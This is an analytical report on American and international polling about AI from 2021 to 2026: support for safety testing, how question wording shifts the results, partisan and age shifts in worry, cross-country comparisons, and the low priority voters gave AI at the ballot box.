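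Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with any statement a pollster presents, can also raise support. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll gives an idea of the effect because it asked the same 1,007 people questions in several formats. When they only had to agree or disagree, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems and 84% wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI, though the second statement began by asserting that this risk was serious. Support was lower, at 59%, 65% and 71%, for three testing or review proposals presented with arguments on both sides. The measures differed, so agreement bias cannot explain the whole gap.

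The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents its range of 59% to 78% as proof that support for oversight survives changes in wording. Oversight did win under every wording, but the 78% came from a choice between guardrails and no regulation, and the description of no regulation mentioned no benefit, such as faster medical research or cheaper products. When the alternative was voluntary government review, 65% wanted review to be required and 22% preferred it voluntary. That choice was more realistic because on 2 June, just over a week before the poll, Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit their models voluntarily, as the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported.

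### When the price is losing to China

Opponents of mandatory testing usually argue that it slows American companies down and that China will benefit. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters about a similar trade-off in December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten favoured careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News drew its sample at random from a national voter file, and a Democratic and a Republican firm ran the poll together, so neither an opt-in panel nor an advocate's wording explains the result. The share of voters extremely or very concerned about AI was 63%, seven points higher than two years earlier.

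The Fox News result is almost the same as Gallup's 80%, but neither question asked people to accept the risk that China might get ahead. Gallup mentioned slower development but no rival, and Fox News mentioned China only as a reason to go fast. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* (2024) reports that in a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. That wording made caution even easier to choose, because people who worried about China could see it as protection.

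Four polls from May and June 2026 asked Republicans or Trump voters about AI safety, and the results were very different. A May poll asked about the trade-off explicitly. POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) gives its results for people who voted for Trump in 2024, divided by whether they identify with his MAGA movement.

| Poll | Who answered | Choice | Safety side | Other side |
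|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | Trump voters | Support or oppose the White House's proposal to vet AI systems | 90% | 3% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Republican voters | Testing required by law, or voluntary or no testing | 71% | 29% |
| AI Policy Institute | Republican likely voters | Government review before release, or no new reviews and a focus on quick development | 62% | 23% |
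| POLITICO | Trump voters outside MAGA | Safe, well-regulated AI even if China develops it faster, or beating China even with fewer safeguards | 54% | – |
| POLITICO | MAGA Trump voters | Same as above | 42% | 42% |

Support was lower when questions asked people to give up more. At most 54% of Trump voters in POLITICO's poll put safety ahead of beating China, whatever the mix of MAGA and other Trump voters. A year earlier, 79% of Republicans in Gallup's survey put safety and data-security rules ahead of speed. The two groups are not identical, and some opinions may have changed in between, but naming China as the winner probably explains much of the gap of at least 25 points. Politicians who oppose testing can therefore persuade part of the public by citing competition with China, even though testing is popular when pollsters ask about it alone.

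Most Americans support testing frontier models, but the share depends on how the question is worded. In national polls that gave an opposing argument or a less strict alternative, between about 60% and 80% chose testing or other safety rules. Support for slowing AI down depended just as much on wording in 2023. AI Impacts, a research group, collected polls from that year in which 33% wanted to slow development when they could also choose to keep the current pace, and 56% agreed with a message in favour of slowing. The AI Policy Institute's figure was 72%. Support could therefore appear to follow almost any trend from 2023 to 2026, depending on which two polls are compared.

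The poll questions with the most similar wording show no fall in support. Support for testing decision-making software was nearly the same in August 2025 as in February 2024, and among voters with an opinion, support for safety checks before release was about as high in June 2026 as in July 2023. Both comparisons could have missed a drop of a few points, but they would very likely have shown a collapse large enough to explain why the federal government abandoned its testing rules.

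## Did every group's views move the same way?

Pew's national figure for worry about AI was 52% in both August 2023 and June 2026, but Republicans became less worried over those years and Democrats more worried. Young adults' worry also rose sharply, while people aged 50 to 64 became less worried. The national figure looks flat because these changes almost cancelled out.

### Republicans and Democrats changed places

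Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) puts the gap in Pew Research Center's surveys at about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023. By June 2025 Pew found almost no gap, because the share of Republicans who were worried had fallen by nine points since 2023 and the share of Democrats had risen by five. Pew's report of 16 September 2026 showed that Democrats were more worried than Republicans. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

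| More concerned than excited about AI | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | about 46% | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 50% | 52% |

The Republican figures for 2021 and 2023 are derived from the gap and from the nine-point fall. Worry rose by a similar amount in both parties until 2023, so their views moved apart only after that year's warnings.

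If each party, with its leaners, makes up about 47% of adults, the changes from 2023 to 2025 affect the national figure like this:

Republicans: −9 × 0.47 ≈ −4.2 points

Democrats: +5 × 0.47 ≈ +2.4 points

national change ≈ −1.9 points

Pew's national figure fell by two points over that period. The same sum for 2025 to 2026 gives a rise of 1.9 points (−1 × 0.47 + 5 × 0.47), and the national figure rose by two.

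The split between the parties is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2025 survey included roughly 2,400 people from each party, so a change within a party has to exceed about 3 points to be distinguishable from sampling error, or 3.5 points when the comparison includes the smaller 2026 survey. The Republican fall and both Democratic rises are larger than that, but the one-point Republican change after 2025 is not.

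People switching parties could have shifted the figures without anyone changing their mind about AI, but only slightly. Even if everyone who joined the Republicans after 2023 was only as worried as the average Democrat that year (46%), newcomers would have to make up about 70% of the party to bring its figure down from 59% to 50%.

Worry fell after 2023 among Republicans, whose party took over the federal government in 2025. A Republican politician who listened mainly to Republican voters would have had some reason to think that alarm was fading. But in YouGov's polls on human extinction, conservatives were about as concerned in September 2026 as in 2023.

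Other polls from 2026 found wider gaps than Pew's seven points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In a Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents had an unfavourable one. Pew's gap may be smaller partly because some people who disagree chose the same middle answer.

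The parties still agree on some things. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

### Confidence in government and in AI companies

The parties also switched positions on whether the government can regulate AI effectively. Republicans were more skeptical in August 2024, but Democrats were more skeptical by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

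| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Among all adults, distrust of companies was 59% both times, but it fell seven points among Republicans and rose six points among Democrats.

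The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual survey of corporate reputations, shows a similar split over individual companies. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by 2026 (Axios, 2026). The Harris Poll bases each company's score on about 325 people, probably around 150 from each party. In samples that small, a one-point gap is indistinguishable from no gap, but a 12-point gap is less likely to be due to chance.

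Republican trust has not risen steadily, though. Gallup found that the share of Republicans with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI in general fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. That was the largest drop of any political group, although Republicans were still the most trusting.

### Young adults and people aged 50 to 64

Pew Research Center drew attention to a large rise in concern among adults under 30 since 2023, but its figures also show a fall almost as large among people aged 50 to 64.

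| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% | +13 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% | −12 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% | −2 |

An age group that makes up a quarter of the 2026 sample has about 870 people, so a change between two groups of that size has to exceed roughly 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Both large changes are more than twice that. The young adults' dip in 2024 was only three points and could easily be chance. Among people aged 50 to 64, worry fell in three surveys in a row, so a single odd sample is unlikely to be the cause.

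These changes also nearly cancel out. If the four age groups make up about 20%, 33%, 24% and 23% of adults, the first two add 2.6 and 1.0 points to the national figure and the last two subtract 2.9 and 0.5, for a net change of about +0.2. Without the fall among people aged 50 to 64, Pew's national figure would have risen by about three points since 2023.

Gallup found an even steeper rise among young adults. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Gallup's national figures make it possible to estimate the share among everyone older, if adults under 30 are a fifth of the population:

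2023: (40 − 0.2 × 30) / 0.8 = 42.5%

2024: (31 − 0.2 × 27) / 0.8 = 32%

2026: (39 − 0.2 × 47) / 0.8 = 37%

Most of the 2024 fall in Gallup's national figure came from people aged 30 and over. The share of them with negative views dropped by more than ten points, compared with three points among young adults. By 2026 the older group's share had risen by only about half as much as it had fallen, but the national figure was almost back to its 2023 level because young adults had become much more negative.

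Axios points out that age and party overlap, since younger voters lean left, but this accounts for little of the rise in worry among young adults. From 2023 to 2026, worry rose by ten points among Democrats and fell by ten among Republicans. If 60% of young adults were Democrats and 40% Republicans, and they had moved only as much as their parties did, their figure would have risen by two points (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). It rose by 13, which is more than the ten points expected even if all of them were Democrats.

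Ageing explains only a little of the fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64. Over three years, about a fifth of that group turned 65, and people who had been in their late forties, a less worried group in 2023, took their place. This would lower the figure by roughly two points, but it fell by 12.

### Following party leaders or distrusting the other side

On unfamiliar issues, people often follow signals from the politicians they support, which political scientists call party cues. This is likely with AI because it is new and technical. President Trump has embraced the technology, which Axios thinks may have reassured some Republicans. The Harris Poll also partly attributes Republicans' greater trust in AI companies to his administration. Neither organisation tested its interpretation of the results.

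But people may also have changed their views without hearing any message about AI, because they distrust whatever the other party oversees. Confidence in the government fits this explanation very well. In August 2024, under President Biden, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. When Pew asked its differently worded question about trust in March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans had little or no trust. Neither the change in wording nor anything that happened in AI over those seven months would normally turn a 16-point gap into an 18-point gap in the opposite direction.

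In the same survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU. Few Americans are likely to know much about European AI law, so many of these answers probably reflect how people feel about the governments themselves.

For general worry about AI, the two explanations are much harder to tell apart. The governing party is also the one promoting AI, so both predict calmer Republicans and more anxious Democrats. Pew's series covers only one change of president. The explanations would predict different reactions if a governing party turned against AI. Its supporters should become more worried if they follow their leaders, and stay relatively calm if they mainly trust their own side in office. A pollster could settle the matter sooner by telling a random half of respondents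 what Trump thinks about an AI policy and comparing their answers with those of the other half.

Views of individual companies offer a rough substitute for that experiment. Anthropic, another leading AI developer, angered the Trump administration in early 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Republicans and Democrats rated its reputation only one point apart, compared with 12 points for OpenAI. If Republicans had warmed to AI companies just because their own party was in power, we would expect them to have favoured Anthropic too. This suggests that they were following party cues, but Axios gives no earlier score for Anthropic, so the gap may already have been small before the dispute.

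Public opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, shows the limits of a president's influence. Trump has vocally supported them, but *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share of adults who thought they were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% in January 2026 to 49% by August. The share who thought they were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%. Kennedy does not divide these results by party, but many Republicans almost certainly turned against data centres too. If the views of the 47% of adults who are Republicans or lean that way had not changed, the 19-point rise on quality of life would have required a 36-point rise among everyone else in seven months (19 / 0.53).

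A September poll on AI's environmental effects suggests the same. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans had grown more concerned about these effects over the previous year. People can see a building site or an electricity bill for themselves, so they may rely less on politicians' opinions. But some state and local politicians have also opposed data centres, and Republicans may have been following them.

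Lower general worry hasn't turned Republicans against safety rules either. In the May 2026 poll of Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 81% would let the federal government delay an AI system's release if national security experts found that it posed a serious cyber or biological threat. Respondents were asked to assume the danger was real, which makes it easy to say yes. Trump was considering government tests at the time, so the result could reflect party cues as easily as independent judgement.

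### Fear for jobs or experience of AI

Young adults may have become more worried because they expect AI to take the jobs they are about to apply for. They may also have used AI more than other people and disliked what they found. Pew's surveys are a simple test of both ideas because they show how each age group changed between 2024 and 2026. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for chatbot use.

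| Age group | Use AI chatbots | Expect fewer US jobs | Change in share more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% to 66% (+11) | 61% to 73% (+12) | +16 |
| 30–49 | 41% to 61% (+20) | 66% to 74% (+8) | +4 |
| 50–64 | 25% to 42% (+17) | 69% to 72% (+3) | −9 |
| 65 and over | 12% to 23% (+11) | 58% to 63% (+5) | 0 |

Worry about jobs matches the pattern well. Ranking the four age groups by how much more pessimistic they became about jobs gives the same order as ranking them by how much more concerned they became about AI. With only four groups, an exact match would happen by chance about one time in 24, so this is only suggestive. Growth in chatbot use does not match the pattern. Use grew most among people aged 30 to 49, whose worry rose only slightly, and it grew equally among the youngest and oldest adults, whose worry changed very differently. The increases in use are approximate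 because Pew changed its question about chatbots between the two surveys.

Gallup's results support the jobs explanation for young adults. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75%, while the share who expected it to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. But pessimism about jobs evidently does not make everyone more concerned. The share expecting job losses also rose among people aged 45 to 59, from 75% to 84%, in a year when Pew found people aged 50 to 64 becoming less worried about AI.

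People may also be pessimistic about jobs because they already dislike AI. In the Axios Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their own career opportunities and wages. The two parties' supporters do somewhat different kinds of work, but politics may also affect what people say about their prospects. Views differed modestly by generation, with 42% of Generation Z expecting harm to people like them, compared with 39% of Generation X, 37% of baby boomers and 33% of millennials.

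The trend might reflect how people use chatbots, since how often they use them does not explain it. Adults under 30 and those aged 30 to 49 are about equally likely to use chatbots daily (31% and 34%), yet 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to be bad for society, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49. Young users are also more likely to think that chatbots have harmed them. Among chatbot users, about 30% of those under 30 said the tools hurt their creativity (20/66), compared with 23% of those aged 30 to 49 (14/61) and 17% of those aged 50 to 64 (7/42). Pew asked this only in 2026, so we cannot tell whether such complaints became more common as worry increased.

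Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes a gap in views between heavy AI users and the general public. But people may use AI heavily because of views they already held, so a comparison at a single date cannot show whether using AI changed their opinions. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would give stronger evidence, by showing whether their worry changes after they start using AI or after their job prospects get worse. Pew interviews some members of its panel more than once, so it may already have data that could test this.

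## Did concern change the same way outside the United States?

Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions after 2023, so American politics may explain part of the trend in American opinion. People in other countries had different politics but encountered the same chatbots at about the same time. If their concern changed in a similar way, the technology and the news about it probably mattered more than anything specific to the United States.

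Worry about AI rose almost everywhere between 2021 and 2023 and then levelled off on average, much as it did among Americans. Opinion turned more negative in both the United States and Britain in 2025–26, but there is little evidence that this happened worldwide.

### Ipsos's surveys in about 30 countries

The polling company Ipsos asks people whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". It first asked this in late 2021. Every year since 2023, it has asked this and whether these products make people excited. The table combines results from Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about AI* (2022), Ipsos (2024) and Ipsos (2025).

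| | Nervous, late 2021 | Nervous / excited, 2023 | Nervous / excited, 2024 | Nervous / excited, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all countries | 39% | 52% / 54% | 50% / 53% | 53% / 52% |
| United States | 52% | 63% / 36% | 64% / 34% | 64% / 38% |
| Britain | 50% | 65% / 42% | 64% / 38% | 61% / 37% |
| France | 32% | 52% / 36% | 49% / 39% | 50% / 40% |
| Germany | 37% | 46% / 43% | 44% / 46% | 46% / 45% |
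| Japan | 20% | 23% / 51% | 25% / 47% | 29% / 46% |
| South Korea | 32% | 44% / 76% | 40% / 73% | 40% / 69% |
| Indonesia | – | 48% / 75% | 48% / 76% | 43% / 80% |

Nervousness increased between 2021 and 2023 in every country that took part both times. It rose 11 points in the United States, close to the average of 12, compared with 15 in Britain and 20 in France. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys is an obvious possible cause, but the surveys were about 18 months apart, too far to show when the change happened.

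Since then the average has stayed between 50% and 53%. Ipsos changes its list of countries from year to year. China and New Zealand, for example, were in the 2024 survey but not the 2025 one. Averaging only the 29 countries that took part in all three years gives 51.5%, 50.4% and 52.6%, almost the same as the published figures, so the changes to the list did not create the plateau.

The flat average hides changes in some countries. Ipsos interviewed 23,216 people in 2025, or about 770 per country. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a change between two surveys would have to exceed about 5 points to stand out from chance. Nervousness changed by more than that in eight of the 29 countries from 2023 to 2025, whereas chance alone would produce one or two such changes. It rose by 11 points in Colombia, 9 in Hungary, 7 in India and 6 in each of Chile,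 Mexico and Japan. It fell by 6 points in both Italy and South Africa. "Levelling off" therefore describes the United States, Britain, France and Germany well, but not every country.

Ipsos also asks whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. The average share agreeing rose slightly, from 54% in 2023 to 56% in 2025. It rose from 37% to 42% in the United States, from 40% to 47% in Australia, from 42% to 49% in Germany and from 40% to 48% in Ireland. In Britain it fell from 46% to 43%, which could be due to chance. In roughly the same years, Gallup found fewer Americans saying that AI did more harm than good. The Ipsos results make it seem less likely that this change was peculiar to Gallup's question or to the United States.

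### Online samples and different habits of answering

Ipsos surveys people online, and its *Global Opinions and Expectations about AI* (2022) notes that the samples in 12 countries, including Brazil, China, India, Mexico and South Africa, tend to be more urban, educated or affluent than the population. The average across countries gives each country equal weight, so Ireland, with five million people, counts as much as India, with well over a billion.

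Countries may also differ in how readily people agree with a pollster's statement. In 2025, 58% of Thais said AI products made them nervous and 79% said AI products made them excited, so at least 37% must have agreed with both. In Japan the figures were 29% and 46%, so at least a quarter of people agreed with neither. Some of this contrast may be real, but some probably comes from differences in how people in each country answer surveys.

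These problems affect comparisons between countries more than comparisons over time, because a bias that stays the same every year cancels out. But very small changes in the average deserve no weight, because published figures for the same year can differ by a point. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, puts the share of people who were nervous in 2025 at 52%, while Ipsos published 53%.

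### How worried Americans are by international standards

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. The median share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was 34%, compared with 50% in the United States in June 2025. Americans were also more likely to have heard or read a lot about AI (47%, compared with a median of 34%).

Gallup began asking about AI in its World Poll only in 2026, so the survey cannot yet show whether concern has changed. No standardised global data existed before then (Lau and Nugroho, 2026, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*). Gallup plans to cover more than 140 countries and has published results for the first 37. Positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The three exceptions were the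 United States, Egypt and Palestine.

The survey's author, Pablo Diego-Rosell, told 404 Media that the Netherlands, Canada, the UK, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also ranked near the top for worry. He said worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). He had not yet seen results for Germany or France.

In Ipsos's figures, high worry seems more typical of rich English-speaking countries than of the West as a whole. In 2025 Australia, Canada, the United States, Ireland and Britain were five of the six most nervous countries. The other was India, at 65%. Germans were less nervous than average, as were the French by a small margin. The two companies' results also differ for the Dutch, who were close to the average in Ipsos's survey.

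Ipsos suggests that distrust of government may explain some of Americans' nervousness. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of the 30 countries. But 58% of people in Singapore were nervous too, even though it had the highest share who trusted their government, at 81%. Trust may better explain excitement, since people in many of the most enthusiastic countries also trust their governments.

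Pessimism about AI's effect on work, at least, is widespread. Pew's 37-country report for 2026 states its main result in its title, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026).

### British surveys from before and after the 2023 jump

Britain has more repeated surveys on AI than most countries, though several are less useful than they look. One of the best was run in November 2022 and again in November 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2023) reports on the first survey, of over 4,000 adults in Britain. The second covered 3,513 people across the whole UK, and NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)* confirms that it used a probability-based panel.

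The share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). The margin of error for the change is about 2 points by the standard formula. Adding Northern Ireland, which has about 3% of the UK's population, could have changed the result by only about one point.

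Worry about particular uses grew too. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (Modhvadia, 2025) repeated questions from the first survey about six uses of AI. For one of them, AI that helps decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, the share concerned rose from 44% to 59%.

These increases are real, but the first survey took place before the alarms of 2023 and the second well after them. The two surveys therefore can't show whether British demand for rules rose sharply in 2023 and then fell slightly. They do show that by November 2024 demand was well above its level in the first survey.

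The UK government's tracker appears to show a large change in the other direction. In its 2023 survey, 14% of people expected AI to have a positive impact on society, 25% expected a negative one and 58% were neutral, according to *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI* from the trade publication UKAuthority. In the 2024 survey, 43% expected a positive impact, 33% expected a negative one and 20% were neutral, according to *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) from DSIT, the UK's technology department. UKAuthority covered the new results in *DSIT tracker shows public increasingly positive about AI* (2024).

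Positive views probably did not triple in a year, so the two sets of figures should not be read as a trend. The neutral share fell by 38 points while the positive and negative shares both rose, as would happen if the researchers had counted mild opinions as neutral in 2023 and as positive or negative in 2024. Trendall (2024), in *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*, points out that the same 2024 study concluded that public perceptions were "dominated by concerns".

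British polls clearly show that concern about AI as a threat to human survival rose in 2023, but not how it changed afterwards. The share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten points that year, after six years of tracking, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). But in the week of the Bletchley summit, only 18% told YouGov that their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* describes these shares as essentially the same as when YouGov last asked.

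YouGov found in December 2025 that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. This was a different question, and it is as easy to agree with as the one behind Quinnipiac's 73% in the United States. The result cannot show whether British fear of extinction dipped in 2024, as American fear seems to have done.

### Did the rise of 2025–26 happen elsewhere?

The strongest evidence from outside the United States comes from ONS (2026), which reports random-sample surveys by Britain's official statistics agency. The share of adults who thought AI brought more risks than benefits was 26% in November 2023, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026. The latest survey had 3,510 respondents, so even if the 2024 survey had only 1,000, the margin of error on the 13-point rise would be about 3 points.

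Fewer people answered "don't know" in 2026, but that explains little of the rise in the share seeing more risks. Among those who gave an opinion, the share rose from 28% (25/90) to 40% (38/95).

A more serious complication is that ONS changed the definition of AI it shows people before they answer. By 2026 it had added self-driving vehicles to the examples and mentioned that AI can work "independently", either of which might make people think of risks. But ONS used the same definition in August 2025 and June 2026, when it asked whether AI would benefit people personally. The share who disagreed rose from 20% to 27% in those ten months, after rising only from 14% to 20% in the previous 21 months.

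In Britain, as in the United States, most of the new pessimists seem to have been neutral before. Since November 2023, the share of Britons who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI would benefit them has fallen from 47% to 37%, while the share who agreed has hardly changed. British age groups were equally likely to see more risks than benefits in 2026, whereas adults under 30 were more negative than everyone else in Gallup's American survey that year.

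Ipsos' *The British reserve* found that 62% of Britons were nervous about AI in 2026, one point more than in 2025. The share who were excited about it fell from 37% to 29%. As in the United States, people became more negative about what AI would do, but the share who said it worried them hardly rose.

Across the 32 countries in the 2026 survey, 50% were nervous, down from 53% in 30 countries the year before. If Ipsos only added two countries to the previous list, those two would have had to average about 5% to cause the fall on their own, or about 20% at most after allowing for rounding. The lowest figure for any country in 2025 was Japan's 29%. So average nervousness did not jump. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes excitement and nervousness as nearly equal worldwide, so excitement cannot have dropped as it did in Britain.

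Americans remained among the more nervous and less excited respondents, together with Canadians, Australians and Britons, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026). Americans were also the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse.

The plateau after 2023 was therefore fairly general, but the later rise in pessimism is established only for the United States and Britain. Pessimism may have risen in other countries without showing up in questions about nervousness, since this kind of question missed most of the change in those two. Only a repeated question about harm or risk could show whether it did, and Gallup's World Poll would provide one if it asked about AI's expected impact again. Trump's presidency is unlikely to have been the main cause of the American rise, since Britons became more pessimistic over the same period under a different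 government.

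## How much does AI matter to voters compared with other issues?

Most Americans tell pollsters they are worried about AI and want more regulation, but saying so doesn't commit them to anything. If they forget about AI when they vote, politicians can safely ignore them. Concern may therefore be widespread but weak, in which case these polls are a poor guide to what voters will demand.

The Argument, the online magazine, found good evidence for this when it surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that exactly a quarter of voters held the first view without the second. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and also ranked AI highly:

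among those who thought extinction likely: 2 / 27 ≈ 7% ranked AI in their top two

among everyone else: (6 − 2) / 73 ≈ 5%

Because of rounding, the first figure could be from about 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, nearly nine in ten people who thought AI would probably end humanity put at least two other issues ahead of AI.

Some respondents probably answered the pollster without much thought. Others may expect extinction to come long after their lifetimes. A person can also take a danger seriously but not see what their vote could do about it.

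Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. Voters in their poll opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. In other polls, people also saw less harm in their own lives. In October, 57% of adults thought AI was bad for society, while 49% thought it was bad for them personally (ABC News, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In a Fox News poll from April, voters who thought AI hurt privacy outnumbered those who thought it helped by 50 points, but the gap was only five points for people's daily lives (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

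### Unprompted answers, lists and ratings

In 2026, pollsters used several methods to measure how much AI mattered to voters. Every month Gallup asks a random telephone sample to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country (Gallup, 2026). Other pollsters let voters choose from a list, as NBC News did in October 2026 (Reason, 2026, *It was a data center election after all*). After the November elections, the Republican firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). NBC's exit poll asked voters to rate how much AI and data centres affected their decision, without comparing them with other issues (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

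| Date in 2026 | Poll | What people had to do | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July | Gallup | Name the country's most important problem, with no list | Under 0.5% every month except April (1%) |
| 29 May–3 June | The Argument | Pick their top two issues | 6% |
| October | NBC News | Pick the country's most important issue | 3% (AI data centres) |
| 3 November | NBC News exit poll | Say how much AI and data centres affected their vote | 56% (crucial or major factor) |
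| November | Cygnal | Say what drove their vote | 1% |

In July, fewer than about six of Gallup's 1,200 respondents named technology as the most important problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that the share was still no higher than 1% in September. The category is "advancement of computers/technology", so it could miss people who said AI was destroying jobs, if Gallup counted them under unemployment. But no more than 3% of respondents named unemployment in any of those seven months, so the total would have been very small even if all of them had been thinking of AI.

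An issue can score low on this question and still be politically important. Abortion and the environment, including climate change, never got more than 1% either, and both have divided the parties for decades. In July, 28% of people named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 11% the cost of living. The question identifies the few problems that dominate people's thinking but is much less useful for ranking the others.

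In the exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor, while only 1% in Cygnal's poll named AI as their main reason. These results are compatible because a voter can call many issues a major factor but can pick only one main reason. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. This is probably not independent confirmation, since the big television networks have long shared an exit poll.

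It is much harder to tell whether AI's importance to voters has changed since 2023. NBC's 3% looks like a rise, and Reason plausibly argues that nobody would have named data centres as their top issue in 2024, but it cites no poll from that year. NBC's March 2026 survey is little help as a baseline because NBC read voters a list of nine issues that did not include AI. Only 1% volunteered a different issue as their first choice. By October some voters were choosing data centres, but the change to the list may explain part of the increase.

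Navigator Research (2026) also left AI off the list of 16 possible priorities for Congress that it offered voters in competitive districts in February 2026. A poll that leaves out an issue cannot show whether that issue fell in the ranking. Gallup does count AI, but in a single category with all other technology. These polls therefore show that AI ranked low in 2026, but not whether it ranked higher or lower in 2023.

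### Dislike without much intensity

NBC News (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026. It found that 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. It also found that 26% felt positive about AI, 46% felt negative and 27% were neutral.

AI's net rating, the positive share minus the negative share, was −20. Of the 14 people, groups and topics that NBC asked about, only the Democratic Party (−22) and Iran (−53) scored lower. *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them*, a Bloomberg report published in The Star, noted that voters liked AI even less than Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, which scored −18. But that two-point difference is well within the margin of error, and voters felt much more strongly about ICE, which 47% rated "very negative", compared with 22% for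 AI. AI's net rating is low largely because few voters feel positive about it, and only 5% feel very positive. This pattern is consistent with concern that is widespread but not intense.

Voters also didn't clearly favor either party on AI. When NBC asked which party would deal better with it, 20% chose the Republicans, 19% chose the Democrats, 24% said they were about the same and 33% said neither would do a good job. No more than 17% said "neither" on any other issue in the poll. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped run the survey, called AI "up for grabs" (Smith, 2026, *Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits*).

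Some voters may have cared about AI but left it out of their decision because they saw no difference between the parties. An issue can't help someone choose between two candidates who seem equally bad on it.

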